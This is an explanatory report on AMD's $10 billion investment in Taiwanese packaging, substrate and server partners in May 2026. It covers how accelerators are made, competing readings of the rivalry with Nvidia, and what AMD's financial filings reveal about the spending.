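# AMD's $10 billion Taiwan investment and its rivalry with Nvidia in AI accelerators

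## What AMD announced in May 2026

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors for personal computers, game consoles and data centres. It owns no chip factories and depends heavily on companies in Taiwan to make its products. On 21 May 2026 AMD announced more than $10 billion of investments in what it called the Taiwan ecosystem, the firms there that turn its designs into working machines. Many reports presented this as an attempt to catch up with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors. The day before, NVIDIA (2026) had reported record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, up 85% from a year earlier. AMD's shares had about doubled that year, according to ANI's *AMD to invest $10 billion in Taiwan's chip ecosystem to advance AI*.

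AMD (2026) said in its press release that the money would expand its partnerships and scale up advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one closely connected unit. Most of the rest of the release was about products. AMD described new packaging methods for Venice, its upcoming server processor, and confirmed that Helios, its first complete AI rack, was on track for large deployments starting in the second half of 2026. It named eleven partner companies and quoted executives from all of them except Wistron, none of whom mentioned a sum.

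AMD left out most of what an investor would need to judge the figure. It did not say how it would divide the $10 billion among the eleven companies, or between packaging and server manufacturing. It published no yearly schedule or list of contracts, and it did not define "investments", which could cover anything from factory equipment to advance payments for goods. In the release's cautionary statement, AMD lists its Taiwan investment plans among its forward-looking statements, the category in US securities law for expectations that may not come true.

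### From design to data centre

The partners do very different jobs, which are easiest to understand by following one AI accelerator from design to delivery.

An accelerator differs from the central processing unit (CPU) that every computer has. A CPU is a generalist: it has a limited number of powerful cores, and each can run a different program and switch quickly between tasks. An accelerator has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not have to wait for one another, so an accelerator finishes the work far sooner. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), descendants of the chips that draw images on screens. AMD sells its server CPUs under the name EPYC and its accelerators under the name Instinct; the Instinct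 generation that goes into Helios is the MI450 Series. (AMD wrote "MI450X" in the May release and "MI455X" in later statements.)

A data centre needs both CPUs and accelerators such as GPUs. The CPU moves data to the accelerators, handles storage, networking and security, and schedules jobs. Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, has put the traditional ratio at about one CPU to four GPUs. She expects it to move closer to one to one as customers adopt AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, according to TrendForce's *AMD’s Lisa Su Reportedly to Visit TSMC for 2nm Capacity* (2026), citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. The ratio matters to AMD because it competes in both markets. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, names Intel and Nvidia as its main competitors in data centres.

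**Design.** AMD's own engineers decide what the accelerator will calculate and how, and produce the detailed layout of the circuits. AMD is "fabless", meaning that it pays other companies to manufacture its chips in their factories, or "fabs". Nvidia is fabless too. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the Taiwanese company TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as makers of its silicon, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of its memory, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its products. To raise output, AMD and Nvidia each have to persuade other companies to reserve capacity or build more of it. For AMD, spending a large sum on suppliers therefore serves some of the same purpose as building a new factory would for a manufacturer such as Intel.

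**Wafer manufacture.** The layout goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is later cut into many copies of the same chip. TSMC, the world's largest foundry, is a major supplier to AMD, Nvidia and Apple (Avcioglu, 2026). Foundries label each generation of their technology with a length, such as 2 nanometres. The label no longer measures any one part of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. TSMC matters more to AMD than any other company in Taiwan, yet AMD mentioned it nowhere in the $10 billion announcement. TSMC was named in a separate release on the same day.

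A modern accelerator is made of several chips that work as one. In Taipei, Su said AMD had made two bets. One was choosing TSMC, and the other was that as chips grew more complex, designers would have to break them into smaller pieces and join them through packaging. Lee and Blanchard, who reported her remarks for Reuters, added that this approach is now common across the industry.

The package also holds the memory. An accelerator can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so designers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The short distance allows a very large number of connections. These are delicate to make, and most leading accelerators use CoWoS, a family of packaging techniques developed by TSMC. AMD uses one version, CoWoS-L, to link chips side by side, and another TSMC technique, SoIC-X,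 to stack them.

The three packaging partners AMD named are separate from TSMC. ASE and Powertech Technology (PTI) are Taiwanese packaging and testing specialists, and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) is a subsidiary of ASE. AMD is developing the Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB), a method that links neighbouring chips through small bridges, with ASE and SPIL. PTI has qualified a version made on panels instead of wafers. In the announcement, AMD explicitly linked EFB to the Venice CPU but did not state that the MI450 Series would use it, which weakens the case for reading the $10 billion as money for accelerators.

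AMD also did not name an HBM supplier. It had signed a memorandum with Samsung in March on next-generation AI memory, and supply-chain sources told the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES that AMD urgently needed more memory capacity (*AMD deepens Taiwan supply chain ties with US$10B-plus push*, 2026).

**Substrate.** The contacts on the underside of the joined chips are too small and too close together to connect directly to an ordinary circuit board. A substrate is a layered board that sits between the two. Its internal wiring spreads the contacts out to a wider spacing and carries power and signals in and out. AMD's release named three Taiwanese substrate makers, Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, and gave each only a sentence or two. Substrates are a constraint because an accelerator cannot go into a server without one. Su said the investment would focus on substrates, advanced packaging and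 the manufacture of rack-scale systems.

**Server assembly.** Much of the work of building servers around the packaged accelerators falls to original design manufacturers (ODMs), which design and build servers that they or other companies sell. The largest cloud companies often buy AMD's processors in custom servers that ODMs build for them. AMD named Sanmina, Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec as manufacturing partners for Helios.

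Unlike the other three, Sanmina is an American company, and Lee and Blanchard left it out of their list of AMD's Taiwanese partners. Its role goes back to March 2025, when AMD bought the server builder ZT Systems. AMD kept the design engineers and sold the manufacturing business to Sanmina in October 2025. The purchase gave AMD the skills to design whole systems while leaving the manufacturing to others, much as it does with chips. AMD did not say in May whether any of the $10 billion would go to Sanmina.

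**Rack.** The last step is to fit the servers into a cabinet and connect them so closely that the customer can operate them as one computer, called a rack-scale system. Helios combines MI450 Series accelerators with Venice CPUs, networking and AMD's ROCm software. AIC, the last of the eleven partners, works on the rack's mechanical structure and on the compute trays, the shelves that hold the processors. Buyers measure orders for such systems by the electrical power they will draw. AMD promised "multi-gigawatt deployments" of Helios, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In October 2025, OpenAI had agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting with one gigawatt of the MI450 Series.

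A delay at any of these steps holds up everything after it. AMD could get enough silicon from TSMC and still ship too few accelerators because it lacked packaging, memory or substrates. The investment therefore makes industrial sense, whatever its effect on AMD's rivalry with Nvidia.

### Su's visit and the news about Venice

Su landed in Taiwan on 20 May, after an AMD developer event in Shanghai and a meeting in Beijing with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. DIGITIMES reported that her programme was much like that of her April 2025 visit, with a meeting at TSMC, a dinner for suppliers and a public forum. The investment announcement was unusual. She arrived before Computex, Taipei's large computer trade show, and before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Supply-chain sources told DIGITIMES that AMD had skipped the show because Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm would crowd it with their own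 presentations.

Before the visit, sources quoted in Commercial Times expected Su to ask TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, for more 2-nanometre and advanced packaging capacity. She met Wei, but neither company published what they agreed, if anything. On 21 May she had dinner with suppliers and customers. The guest list included dozens of companies, among them ASE, Nan Ya PCB, Wistron and PC makers such as Asus and Gigabyte.

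AMD issued a companion release the same day, and its *Press Releases* page lists both announcements at 1:35 a.m. US Eastern time, early afternoon in Taipei. In the companion release, AMD (2026) announced that Venice, the sixth generation of its EPYC server CPUs, was ramping production, moving from first output towards full volume, in Taiwan on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, with production in Arizona to follow. DIGITIMES went a little further and reported that Venice had entered mass production.

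Venice was the first high-performance computing chip to reach that stage on the new process. TSMC had started volume production on the process late in 2025, and Apple reportedly took most of the early capacity for consumer devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD begins production ramp of 256-core EPYC Venice*. Server chips are larger and more complex than phone chips, so it is harder to get enough working ones from each wafer when a process is new. Reaching this stage was a solid technical achievement for AMD, but in CPUs rather than AI accelerators.

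AMD did not present the $10 billion as funding for the Venice ramp, and a chip already in production in May cannot have depended on an investment announced that afternoon. Some coverage combined the two announcements, including Focus Taiwan's *AMD unveils US$10 billion Taiwan AI investment* (2026), which put both in one headline. The two are related because every Helios rack needs Venice CPUs as well as accelerators.

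In the investment release, Su wrote that by joining AMD's processors with its partners' manufacturing, "we are enabling integrated, rack-scale AI infrastructure". The wording fits a company that wants to sell complete racks, as Nvidia does. In Taipei the next day, she talked more about CPUs. She told reporters she had come to make sure that suppliers could support a significant increase in CPU production, because demand had run well ahead of what anyone at AMD had predicted a year earlier. On the $10 billion, she said AMD would "coinvest" with partners, who needed a long lead time to secure land, buildings and equipment. Wang (2026), in *AMD to promote packaging ecosystem* for the Taipei Times, reported that the aim was to have capacity ready from later in 2026 through 2029, which was the closest AMD came to giving a timetable.

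At the forum held by the Taiwanese magazine CommonWealth on 22 May, someone asked Su how AMD could compete with Nvidia. According to Focus Taiwan's *AMD CEO says rapid AI growth brings CPUs back into focus* (2026), she answered that the data-centre market could pass $1 trillion within three to four years and would need CPUs, GPUs and chips built for single customers or tasks. She argued that AMD's advantage was that "we have all of these components", and singled out CPUs as the field where it was "very, very strong". The article does not report her mentioning the $10 billion in her answer.

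## How analysts and investors read the move

Few named analysts commented on the Taiwan investment itself in May. Much of the coverage repeated a line about Nvidia that journalists include in almost any story about AMD. Palyekar (2026), in *AMD plans to invest over $10 billion across Taiwan’s AI sector*, wrote for Reuters that analysts and investors see AMD as a leading challenger to Nvidia's dominance, but named no analyst, and the view was not specific to the investment. Quartz reported that analysts attributed the doubling of AMD's share price since January to growing confidence that it could compete with Nvidia, again without naming anyone. AFP's report, published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia rival AMD invests $12.8b in Taiwan chip industry* (the sum is in Singapore dollars), quoted no analyst.

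Brokers wrote a good deal about AMD in May, but mostly before it announced the $10 billion investment. On 6 May, the day after AMD reported its first-quarter results, JPMorgan, Cantor Fitzgerald and Morgan Stanley raised their price targets (the share prices their analysts expect the stock to reach) and Needham upgraded the stock to "buy", according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Sets New 52-Week High*. Those analysts were judging the results, two weeks before the announcement.

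The remaining sources are Lisa Su's explanations, the trade press, unnamed people in the supply chain, and commentary for private investors. Between them, they support four quite different accounts of what AMD was doing.

### The share price on 21 and 22 May

AMD published the announcement overnight, New York time, so 21 May was the first US trading day when investors could react.

| | 20 May (day before) | 21 May | 22 May |
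|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | +8.1% | about +0.5% | +4.7% (early afternoon) |
| Nvidia | +1.2% | −1.8% | −1.9% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | +4.5% | +1.3% | +2.4% (early afternoon), +1.9% (close) |

The PHLX index tracks large chip companies whose shares trade in the United States. AMD did worse than the index on 21 May, the day of the news, closing at $449.59. It beat the index on 22 May and at one point reached $481.41, its highest price in a year.

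Too much else happened on those two days to conclude that investors were moving money from Nvidia to AMD because of Taiwan. Nvidia published its results after the market closed on 20 May, so investors reacted to both companies' news in the same session. *Stocks navigate choppy session as oil prices swing* (2026), from the market news service Briefing.com, attributes Nvidia's fall to investors having come to expect blowout results. The wider market also swung that day on reports about Iran's uranium and a possible peace agreement.

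The gain on 22 May followed Su's appearances in Taipei, which took place overnight New York time. *Broad gains, tech leadership keep major averages firmly higher* (Briefing.com, 2026) linked the rise to AMD's plans to increase CPU production with Taiwanese partners and did not mention the $10 billion investment. Other CPU designers were rising too. Qualcomm was up 11% at the same hour, and Arm, whose designs many CPU makers license, gained 47% over the week, according to fnnews (2026). Strong results from Lenovo had also lifted computer makers such as Dell.

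One way to look for an announcement's effect is to compare the stock's move with the move expected from the index. *Stock Market Update* shows that on 20 May, before the announcement, AMD's shares rose 1.8 times as much as the index. At that ratio, they would have gained about 2.3% on 21 May, but they rose only half a percent. By early afternoon on 22 May they were up 4.7%, compared with an expected gain of about 4.3%. A single day is a poor basis for the ratio, and a proper study would use months of prices, but this comparison shows no sign of a large jump caused by the Taiwan news.

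Investors may also have already expected an investment like this. In early May AMD's shares cost about 42 times the profit analysts forecast for the coming year, against about 21 times for Nvidia, according to The Standard's *AMD shares hit record high spark global chips rally*. Investors who pay that much are assuming years of rapid growth, which AMD cannot achieve without more packaging and substrates. News that AMD was arranging that supply might therefore justify the existing share price without raising it.

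### A bid to catch Nvidia

Headlines presented the investment as AMD buying the capacity to build whole AI systems so that it can close the gap with Nvidia. The Taiwanese technology site TechNews ran the boldest, *挑戰輝達霸主地位！AMD 砸百億美元深耕台灣，點名 5 大台廠組 AI 聯軍* (2026), which describes AMD challenging Nvidia's supremacy through an "AI alliance" of Taiwanese manufacturers. Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, reported that AMD had strengthened its accelerators, server CPUs and rack-scale systems to compete more directly with Nvidia, though it was describing AMD's strategy rather than the investment in particular.

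AMD and Nvidia can both buy advanced silicon from TSMC, so a better manufacturing process does not by itself give either company a lasting lead. Converge Digest's *AMD commits 10 billion to Taiwan ecosystem* called advanced packaging one of the most strategic battlegrounds in AI infrastructure, because gains in server performance increasingly depend on how designers join chips, memory and substrates. Production volume also depends on these steps. Vested Finance's *AMD is doubling down on Taiwan*, a post for the investment platform's customers, argued that supply chains and the ability to deliver at scale would help decide the contest with Nvidia, along with better chips.

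AMD's choice of partners fits this account well. They cover almost every step after the wafer is made, including the assembly of complete servers, and AMD would have little reason to involve four server manufacturers if it only wanted more processors to sell. The timing was also favourable. TechNews wrote that data-centre customers were looking for alternatives to Nvidia and that AMD stood to benefit most. Large buyers have a reason to want AMD to succeed even if they keep buying mainly from Nvidia, because having a second supplier helps them bargain with the first.

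Nauman Khan went further in Barchart's *A 10 Billion Reason to Buy AMD Stock Now* (2026), arguing that the Taiwan spending deepened AMD's "moat", an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. The article is investment commentary, and Khan disclosed no position in the shares. "Moat" seems too strong, because a substrate maker could use AMD's money to build a production line and then sell the output to Nvidia. The spending protects AMD only to the extent that its contracts reserve the output, and AMD has not published them.

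The view that the investment will help AMD catch up with Nvidia depends on three conditions. Short supply, rather than customers' reluctance to leave Nvidia, must be holding back AMD's accelerator sales. The new capacity must go into accelerators and racks. Helios must work well enough that customers order more after the first deliveries. If any of these conditions fails, AMD could spend the money sensibly and still gain no ground on Nvidia.

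At the CommonWealth forum, Su said the market was too large and too varied for a single winner, according to *AMD蘇姿丰:AI 熱潮才剛進入球賽「第三局」*, an account on the Taiwanese newsletter techsoda1. She did not describe the investment as a way to catch up with Nvidia, but that is only weak evidence against the headlines, because chief executives seldom say in public that they are behind.

### Supply for orders AMD already has

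Su's explanation was more modest. She said at the forum that AMD should share the development and capital costs at the start because it was asking its partners to expand faster, techsoda1 reported.

A substrate maker with a full order book can still need a customer's money to expand, because it has to pay for a new plant years before it sells anything from it. If spending on AI falls in the meantime, the maker is left with an idle factory, while AMD has lost only some sales. The maker will therefore tend to build less than AMD would like. AMD takes on part of that risk by paying some of the cost early.

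AMD had large orders to fill. Quartz reported that, besides its agreement with OpenAI, AMD had a deal with Meta for up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs, beginning with one gigawatt built around a custom version of the MI450. Manali Pradhan, writing for the investment-advice company The Motley Fool, later added Anthropic to the list of customers and put the possible total at 14 gigawatts. Pradhan's article, *AMD Is Investing More Than $10 Billion in Taiwan*, which the broker Webull republished, makes the fullest argument that the investment is meant to secure supply. Pradhan wrote that AMD could win customers and still miss sales if it could not package and assemble enough chips. Pradhan held none of the shares the article discussed, but The Motley Fool owned and recommended AMD, Meta and TSMC.

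Even Pradhan was careful about demand, writing that the spending would pay off if orders turned into large deployments. After the first gigawatt each for OpenAI and Meta, the deployments are due over several years. The capacity AMD needs in 2026 and 2027 can therefore fairly be described as supply for "orders AMD already has", while capacity for 2029 is closer to a bet that customers will go through with the later stages.

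People disagree about whether CoWoS capacity is short. According to the Taipei Times (2026), Su said she was happy with TSMC's progress on CoWoS and did not regard its capacity as a "big concern", though AMD had to plan ahead. Supply-chain sources told DIGITIMES that AMD's emphasis on EFB was a sign that CoWoS remained tight and that AMD had limited access to it. Both accounts call for caution, because Su had met TSMC's chairman that week and had reason to be polite, and the supply-chain sources were anonymous. Both may be right if AMD had enough CoWoS for the chips it was then making but too little for the growth it expected.

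*AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC's CoWoS bottleneck* (2026), from the technology site Borecraft, traced the shortage to substrates. It reported that AMD's three Taiwanese substrate partners had already sold out of the high-end substrates that large processors need, with orders reaching into 2028 and 2029. EFB would not avoid this shortage, because processors packaged with it also need substrates. Borecraft concluded that AMD was mainly paying for substrate and packaging plants to grow quickly enough for both EFB and CoWoS. That explains the investment more convincingly than a switch from one packaging method to the other, and it matches Su's statement that AMD was investing in both.

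Su called memory another pressure point during the same visit, according to DIGITIMES's *Lisa Su's Taiwan Trip* (2026), but none of the eleven partners makes memory chips.

In October, Su said AMD would increase its investment in Taiwan because demand for computing chips still exceeded supply, according to Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026). But that term includes CPUs, which may account for more of the Taiwan investment than most headlines implied.

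### Server CPUs and cheaper packaging

AMD's announcement tied EFB to the Venice CPU. In it, DK Tsai, chairman of AMD's packaging partner PTI, praised the "scalability and cost efficiency" of the panel-based version and said it would support high-volume production of processors like Venice. When reporters asked about EFB, Su called CoWoS a great technology and said AMD was always looking for ways to lower the cost of advanced packaging. These comments suggest that AMD wants to make a very large number of server CPUs cheaply, which is a sound reason to invest but has little directly to do with Nvidia's lead in accelerators.

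Analysts had been discussing AMD's CPUs since its first-quarter results. Matt Britzman of the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown said in early May that AMD's story was "no longer just about having a GPU pipeline to challenge Nvidia", and that CPUs and GPUs would both matter as AI workloads became more demanding, The Standard reported. Jefferies titled a note on AMD "Server CPU Steals the Show", and Wedbush titled one "Long Live the CPU Part Deux", according to Barchart, which gave no dates for them. None of these analysts was discussing the Taiwan investment, so they support this reading only insofar as they thought CPUs were driving AMD's business.

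The server CPU market is big enough to justify the spending even without accelerators. Su expects industry-wide server CPU sales to grow by more than 35% a year and pass $120 billion by 2030, according to TrendForce, citing Reuters. AMD's main rival in that market has long been Intel, so on this view the headlines may be wrong to focus on Nvidia.

Accelerator sales could still benefit indirectly. A Helios rack holds 18 Venice CPUs and 72 accelerators, according to Pradhan. If the ratio of CPUs to accelerators moves towards one to one, as Su expects, a CPU shortage would limit accelerator sales much more. AMD might also use EFB for some packaging that would otherwise need CoWoS, leaving more of its CoWoS capacity for accelerators, but it has not said it plans to do this.

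The view that the investment is about CPUs depends on how AMD uses the packaging capacity between now and 2029, which AMD itself may not have decided. Su said that EFB was at an early stage and that AMD would divide its capacity according to demand. A day after the announcement, DIGITIMES's *AMD backs Taiwan EFB packaging chain to cut CoWoS reliance* suggested a wider purpose, saying that AMD was reportedly building a supply chain to package AI chips without CoWoS. The part of the money meant for manufacturing racks is also hard to explain as a CPU project, so CPUs probably explain the packaging plans better than they explain the whole $10 billion.

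### Why Nvidia may stay ahead anyway

There is a strong case that AMD's money cannot close the gap with Nvidia, though no named analyst seems to have made it in response to the announcement. The first reason is that Nvidia is much larger. AMD's data-centre business, including CPUs, had revenue of $5.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Nvidia's total revenue was $81.6 billion. At that rate, Nvidia takes in $10 billion about every eleven days, and AMD is spending roughly that sum over three years or more.

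Nvidia can use its size as leverage with the same suppliers. The Taipei Times reported that Nvidia is the largest user of CoWoS and that TSMC had been expanding for two years without ending the shortage. A supplier that adds capacity will want to fill it with the biggest and most reliable orders it can get, and many of those come from Nvidia. AMD's investment could enlarge all of Taiwan's packaging and substrate companies without much changing the two rivals' shares of the output.

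Supply is also only part of Nvidia's lead, and packaging plants in Taiwan cannot fix AMD's other two disadvantages. Programmers have written a great deal of AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and a customer who switches to AMD has to move or replace that software. Nvidia was already selling complete racks in May, when AMD had yet to deliver its own, Helios.

The two companies' growth rates strengthen the argument. AMD's data-centre revenue had risen 57% in a year, while Nvidia's total revenue had risen 85%. The quarters do not match exactly and the businesses differ, but AMD was falling further behind Nvidia when it announced the investment. If AMD's data-centre revenue doubled from that level, Nvidia could add as many dollars by growing about 7%.

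The pessimists assume that Nvidia can match or outbid AMD for new capacity, and that customers will keep preferring Nvidia's software and systems enough to wait for them. Both assumptions could fail. Suppliers that depend heavily on one customer often like to have another, and contracts that AMD has paid for in advance might hold even against a larger bidder. Customers that cannot get enough Nvidia chips may decide that moving their software is worth the trouble. AMD may also find room where Nvidia cannot easily follow, for reasons unrelated to packaging in Taiwan. DIGITIMES argued in an analysis from Su's visit that US export restrictions and Chinese scrutiny of Nvidia's high-end chips had given her an opening in China.

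### Facts that would decide between them

Some of these accounts are compatible. AMD may be filling existing orders, many of them for CPUs, while also hoping to gain on Nvidia. The main disagreement is over whether the investment will narrow the gap with Nvidia or only help AMD grow. The answer depends on several things that outsiders can at least partly check.

- **Is the money AMD's own, and what does it get in return?** techsoda1 described a plan for AMD and its partners to invest up to $10 billion jointly, while AMD announced "more than $10 billion in investments". If the figure includes the partners' spending, AMD's share is smaller than the headlines implied. It matters even more whether the contracts reserve capacity for AMD. Without that, the case for catching Nvidia loses much of its force.

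- **Which chips will use the new packaging?** If AMD packages its accelerators with EFB, the investment could raise accelerator output directly. If EFB remains a method for CPUs, the benefit to accelerators has to come through spare CoWoS capacity and a better supply of Venice chips for Helios.

- **Do customers want Helios for its own merits?** To fill its existing orders, AMD needs racks that work and arrive on time. To catch Nvidia it also needs customers who could have had Nvidia's racks and chose AMD's.

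- **Who gets the extra output?** TSMC, the substrate makers and the memory companies all sell to both rivals. AMD gains on Nvidia in volume only if its share of their output rises.

- **What counts as closing the gap?** AMD could take a larger share of the accelerator market while the difference in revenue keeps growing. With 5% of a $400 billion market it would trail a rival with 85% by $320 billion. With 10% of an $800 billion market, and the rival down to 80%, it would trail by $560 billion. An investor in AMD might be delighted with that result, and Nvidia would be further ahead in dollars than before.

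## What the $10 billion consists of

Lisa Su came closest to defining the $10 billion on 22 May. She said AMD would "coinvest" with partners to have capacity ready from late 2026 through 2029, according to the Taipei Times.

It is unclear how much of the money is AMD's own, because "coinvest" could mean that AMD pays half the price of a machine, or that it promises to buy what the machine makes while the partner pays for the machine. The dates are the years in which Su wanted the capacity in use. Suppliers have to spend the money earlier, first on land and buildings and then on equipment, so most of the spending on a packaging line meant to earn revenue in 2029 will probably come in 2027 and 2028.

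### Five ways to fund a supplier

Suppose a substrate maker needs $500 million (an invented figure) for a new production line. A customer without factories, such as AMD, can help in several ways, which differ mainly in who loses money if demand for chips falls before the line has paid for itself.

**Purchase commitments.** AMD signs a contract to buy $500 million of substrates over three years, with a heavy penalty for cancelling. It pays nothing upfront. The supplier finances the production line itself, though it can use the contract to seek a bank loan. AMD discloses the commitment in the notes to its accounts but keeps it off the balance sheet until the goods arrive. If demand falls, AMD must still take the substrates or pay the penalty. This protects the supplier for three years, after which it carries the risk alone.

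In the spring of 2025 the US government restricted exports of AMD's MI308 accelerator, and AMD had to take charges on inventory it could not sell. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, was 40% that quarter. A year later it was 54%. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to 27 June, attributes the improvement mainly to the absence of those charges and to a more profitable mix of products.

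With an **advance payment**, AMD pays part of the price before the supplier has made anything, and the supplier deducts that amount from later bills. The supplier can use the cash to fund its production line without a bank loan. AMD records the advance as an asset, usually under prepaid expenses, because the supplier owes it goods. If demand falls, the contract determines whether AMD gets any of the advance back. AMD can also lose the advance if the supplier goes bankrupt.

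**Equipment placed at a supplier.** AMD buys machines and installs them in the supplier's factory. Because AMD still owns them, it records the purchase as capital spending and deducts the cost from profit over the machines' working lives. If demand falls, AMD is left with idle machines and the supplier with unused factory space. As the owner, AMD can forbid the supplier to use the machines for Nvidia, which gives AMD a strong claim on their output.

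A supplier that borrows from AMD has to repay the loan whether or not AMD's chips sell, so a fall in demand hurts the supplier first. AMD loses money only if the supplier cannot repay. AMD records the loan as an asset and the interest as income.

When AMD takes an **equity stake**, it buys shares in the supplier, or in a joint venture with the supplier, and records them as an investment. It then shares in the supplier's losses and profits, including any profit from working for AMD's rivals. Owning shares does not by itself reserve capacity, so AMD would also need a supply contract.

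One deal can combine several of these. For example, an advance payment normally comes with a commitment to buy, so anyone who adds up the separate lines in AMD's accounts may count the same contract twice.

### Traces in AMD's accounts

AMD's filing for the June quarter covers the months before the announcement and the five weeks after it. The figures below are the filing's closest match for each method.

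| Method | What AMD reported | What else the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $30.276 billion outstanding | Cloud capacity, software and technology licences; all countries |
| Advance payments | $991 million rise in prepaid expenses and other assets in six months | Other prepaid costs; all countries |
| Equipment | $1.197 billion of property and equipment bought in six months | AMD's own sites and equipment |
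| Loans | $100 million outstanding | Nothing else, but the borrower is a joint venture with a Chinese company |
| Equity stakes | $302 million in companies that AMD can influence | AMD's stakes in ventures with the same Chinese company |

The evidence is strongest for advance payments. The $991 million compares with $377 million in the first half of 2025, and AMD said the rise came primarily from prepayments under supply agreements. This is direct evidence that AMD has been paying suppliers early, which is one natural meaning of "coinvest". But AMD did not name the suppliers or their countries, so the money could have gone to a memory maker in South Korea rather than a substrate maker in Taiwan. Some of it may also have been paid before the announcement, which came nearly five months into the half-year.

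AMD's capital spending in the first half of the year was $1.197 billion, well over twice the $494 million of a year earlier. AMD spent $808 million in the second quarter, nearly three times what analysts had expected, and another $648 million in the third, according to Freedom Bunker's *AMD Soars After Blowout $17 Billion Guide* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge. Subtracting the second-quarter figure from the half-year total leaves $389 million for the first quarter, so spending more than doubled in the second, when AMD announced the investment. AMD's "construction in progress", meaning assets it has paid for but not yet put to use, grew from $508 million to $1.148 billion over the half-year.

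These accounts could mean that AMD has begun to buy machines for its partners, or that it is fitting out laboratories in Texas. The best clue to the location is in AMD's annual report, where *Segment Reporting* lists $2.312 billion of property and equipment at the end of 2025, including $1.717 billion in the United States. It includes Taiwan in a group of "other countries" that held $296 million in total, so AMD owned less than $300 million of buildings and machines in Taiwan at that point. If AMD is now equipping Taiwanese factories on any scale, its next annual report should show a sharp rise in the "other countries" figure or a new line for Taiwan.

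AMD has used loans and equity stakes to support packaging before, but with a Chinese partner. AMD (2026) reported in its March-quarter filing that it held 15% of two packaging and testing ventures with affiliates of Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese company. It had also lent one of the ventures $100 million in October 2024, repayable two years later. These stakes are among AMD's equity-method investments, which are holdings in businesses it significantly influences but does not control. The total for those investments rose from $182 million in March to $302 million in June, but AMD's June note on them did not name the companies. Even if the whole increase were a new stake in Taiwan, it would be about 1% of the $10 billion.

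AMD also received Sanmina shares, then worth $154 million, as part of the price when it sold its server manufacturing business to Sanmina in 2025. The shares were therefore not a way of paying for new capacity.

The June filing also includes a larger sum that may not be part of the Taiwan investment. After the quarter ended, AMD entered into "investment commitments" of up to $5 billion, subject to certain conditions, which it expects to pay through 2028. AMD did not name a recipient. Its chip deal with the AI developer Anthropic included a promise to invest in that company, according to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. A customer is at least as likely a recipient as a group of Taiwanese suppliers, especially as AMD made the commitments more than a month after announcing the Taiwan plan.

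### The $30.3 billion of commitments

The biggest figure in the filing is $30.276 billion in what AMD calls unconditional commitments, which are future payments under orders and contracts that it cannot cancel without significant penalties. AMD said these are mainly for wafers, substrates and components, along with computing capacity rented from cloud companies, software and technology licences. Of the three things Su said the Taiwan money would focus on, AMD listed only substrates. The total may well include the other two, packaging services and rack manufacturing.

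Every quarter, AMD publishes the years in which the payments fall due, so the payment schedule eight weeks before the announcement can be compared with the schedule five weeks after it.

| Payments due ($ millions) | At 28 March 2026 | At 27 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | 18,342 | 17,386 | −956 |
| 2027 | 2,721 | 5,474 | +2,753 |
| 2028 | 1,934 | 2,851 | +917 |
| 2029 | 1,930 | 2,528 | +598 |
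| 2030 | 727 | 1,471 | +744 |
| 2031 and later | 8 | 566 | +558 |
| **Total** | **25,662** | **30,276** | **+4,614** |

Fifty-seven percent of the June total was due within six months. Much of that must be ordinary purchases of wafers and components, which AMD turns into products and sells. The amount due in the rest of 2026 barely fell between March and June, even though three months of payments had dropped out of it, because AMD was placing new orders almost as fast as it paid for old ones.

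The years 2027 to 2029 matter more for a plan to build capacity. As of June, payments due in those years totaled $10.853 billion, but the similarity to "more than $10 billion" is probably a coincidence. AMD had already committed $6.585 billion for the same three years by the end of March. The total also includes cloud capacity and software, which often involve contracts lasting years, whereas a chip designer usually pays for wafers within months of ordering them. A good part of the money due in 2028 and 2029 may therefore be for cloud capacity.

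AMD's commitments for 2027 to 2029 grew by $4.268 billion between March and June, an increase that is more informative than the total. Few of those payments could have been made already, so the increase is a fair measure of what AMD added during the quarter. Even if all of it was for Taiwan, it is less than half of the announced $10 billion. Some of it may be rescheduled payments rather than new business, since AMD says it continually adjusts the timing of payments with its suppliers. A payment moved from December 2026 to January 2027, for example, would add to the 2027 figure.

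Spread evenly from the middle of 2026 to the end of 2029, the $10 billion would come to about $2.86 billion a year. AMD's total commitments worldwide exceed that amount by $2.6 billion in 2027, roughly equal it in 2028, at $2.851 billion, and fall about $330 million short of it in 2029. So by June AMD could not have signed binding contracts to spend $10 billion of its own money at an even rate and listed them all in this table.

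That rules out only one version of the plan, and several others fit the same figures. AMD may be paying more in the early years, as would be expected for building factories. It may have signed only some of the contracts by June, five weeks after announcing a plan that runs to 2029. Some of the money may be capital spending or advances it has already paid, neither of which counts as a future commitment. Or the $10 billion may include the partners' spending, as one account of Su's remarks at the forum implied. If AMD were paying half in equal annual amounts, it would pay about $1.43 billion a year, which is well within the figure for every year in the table.

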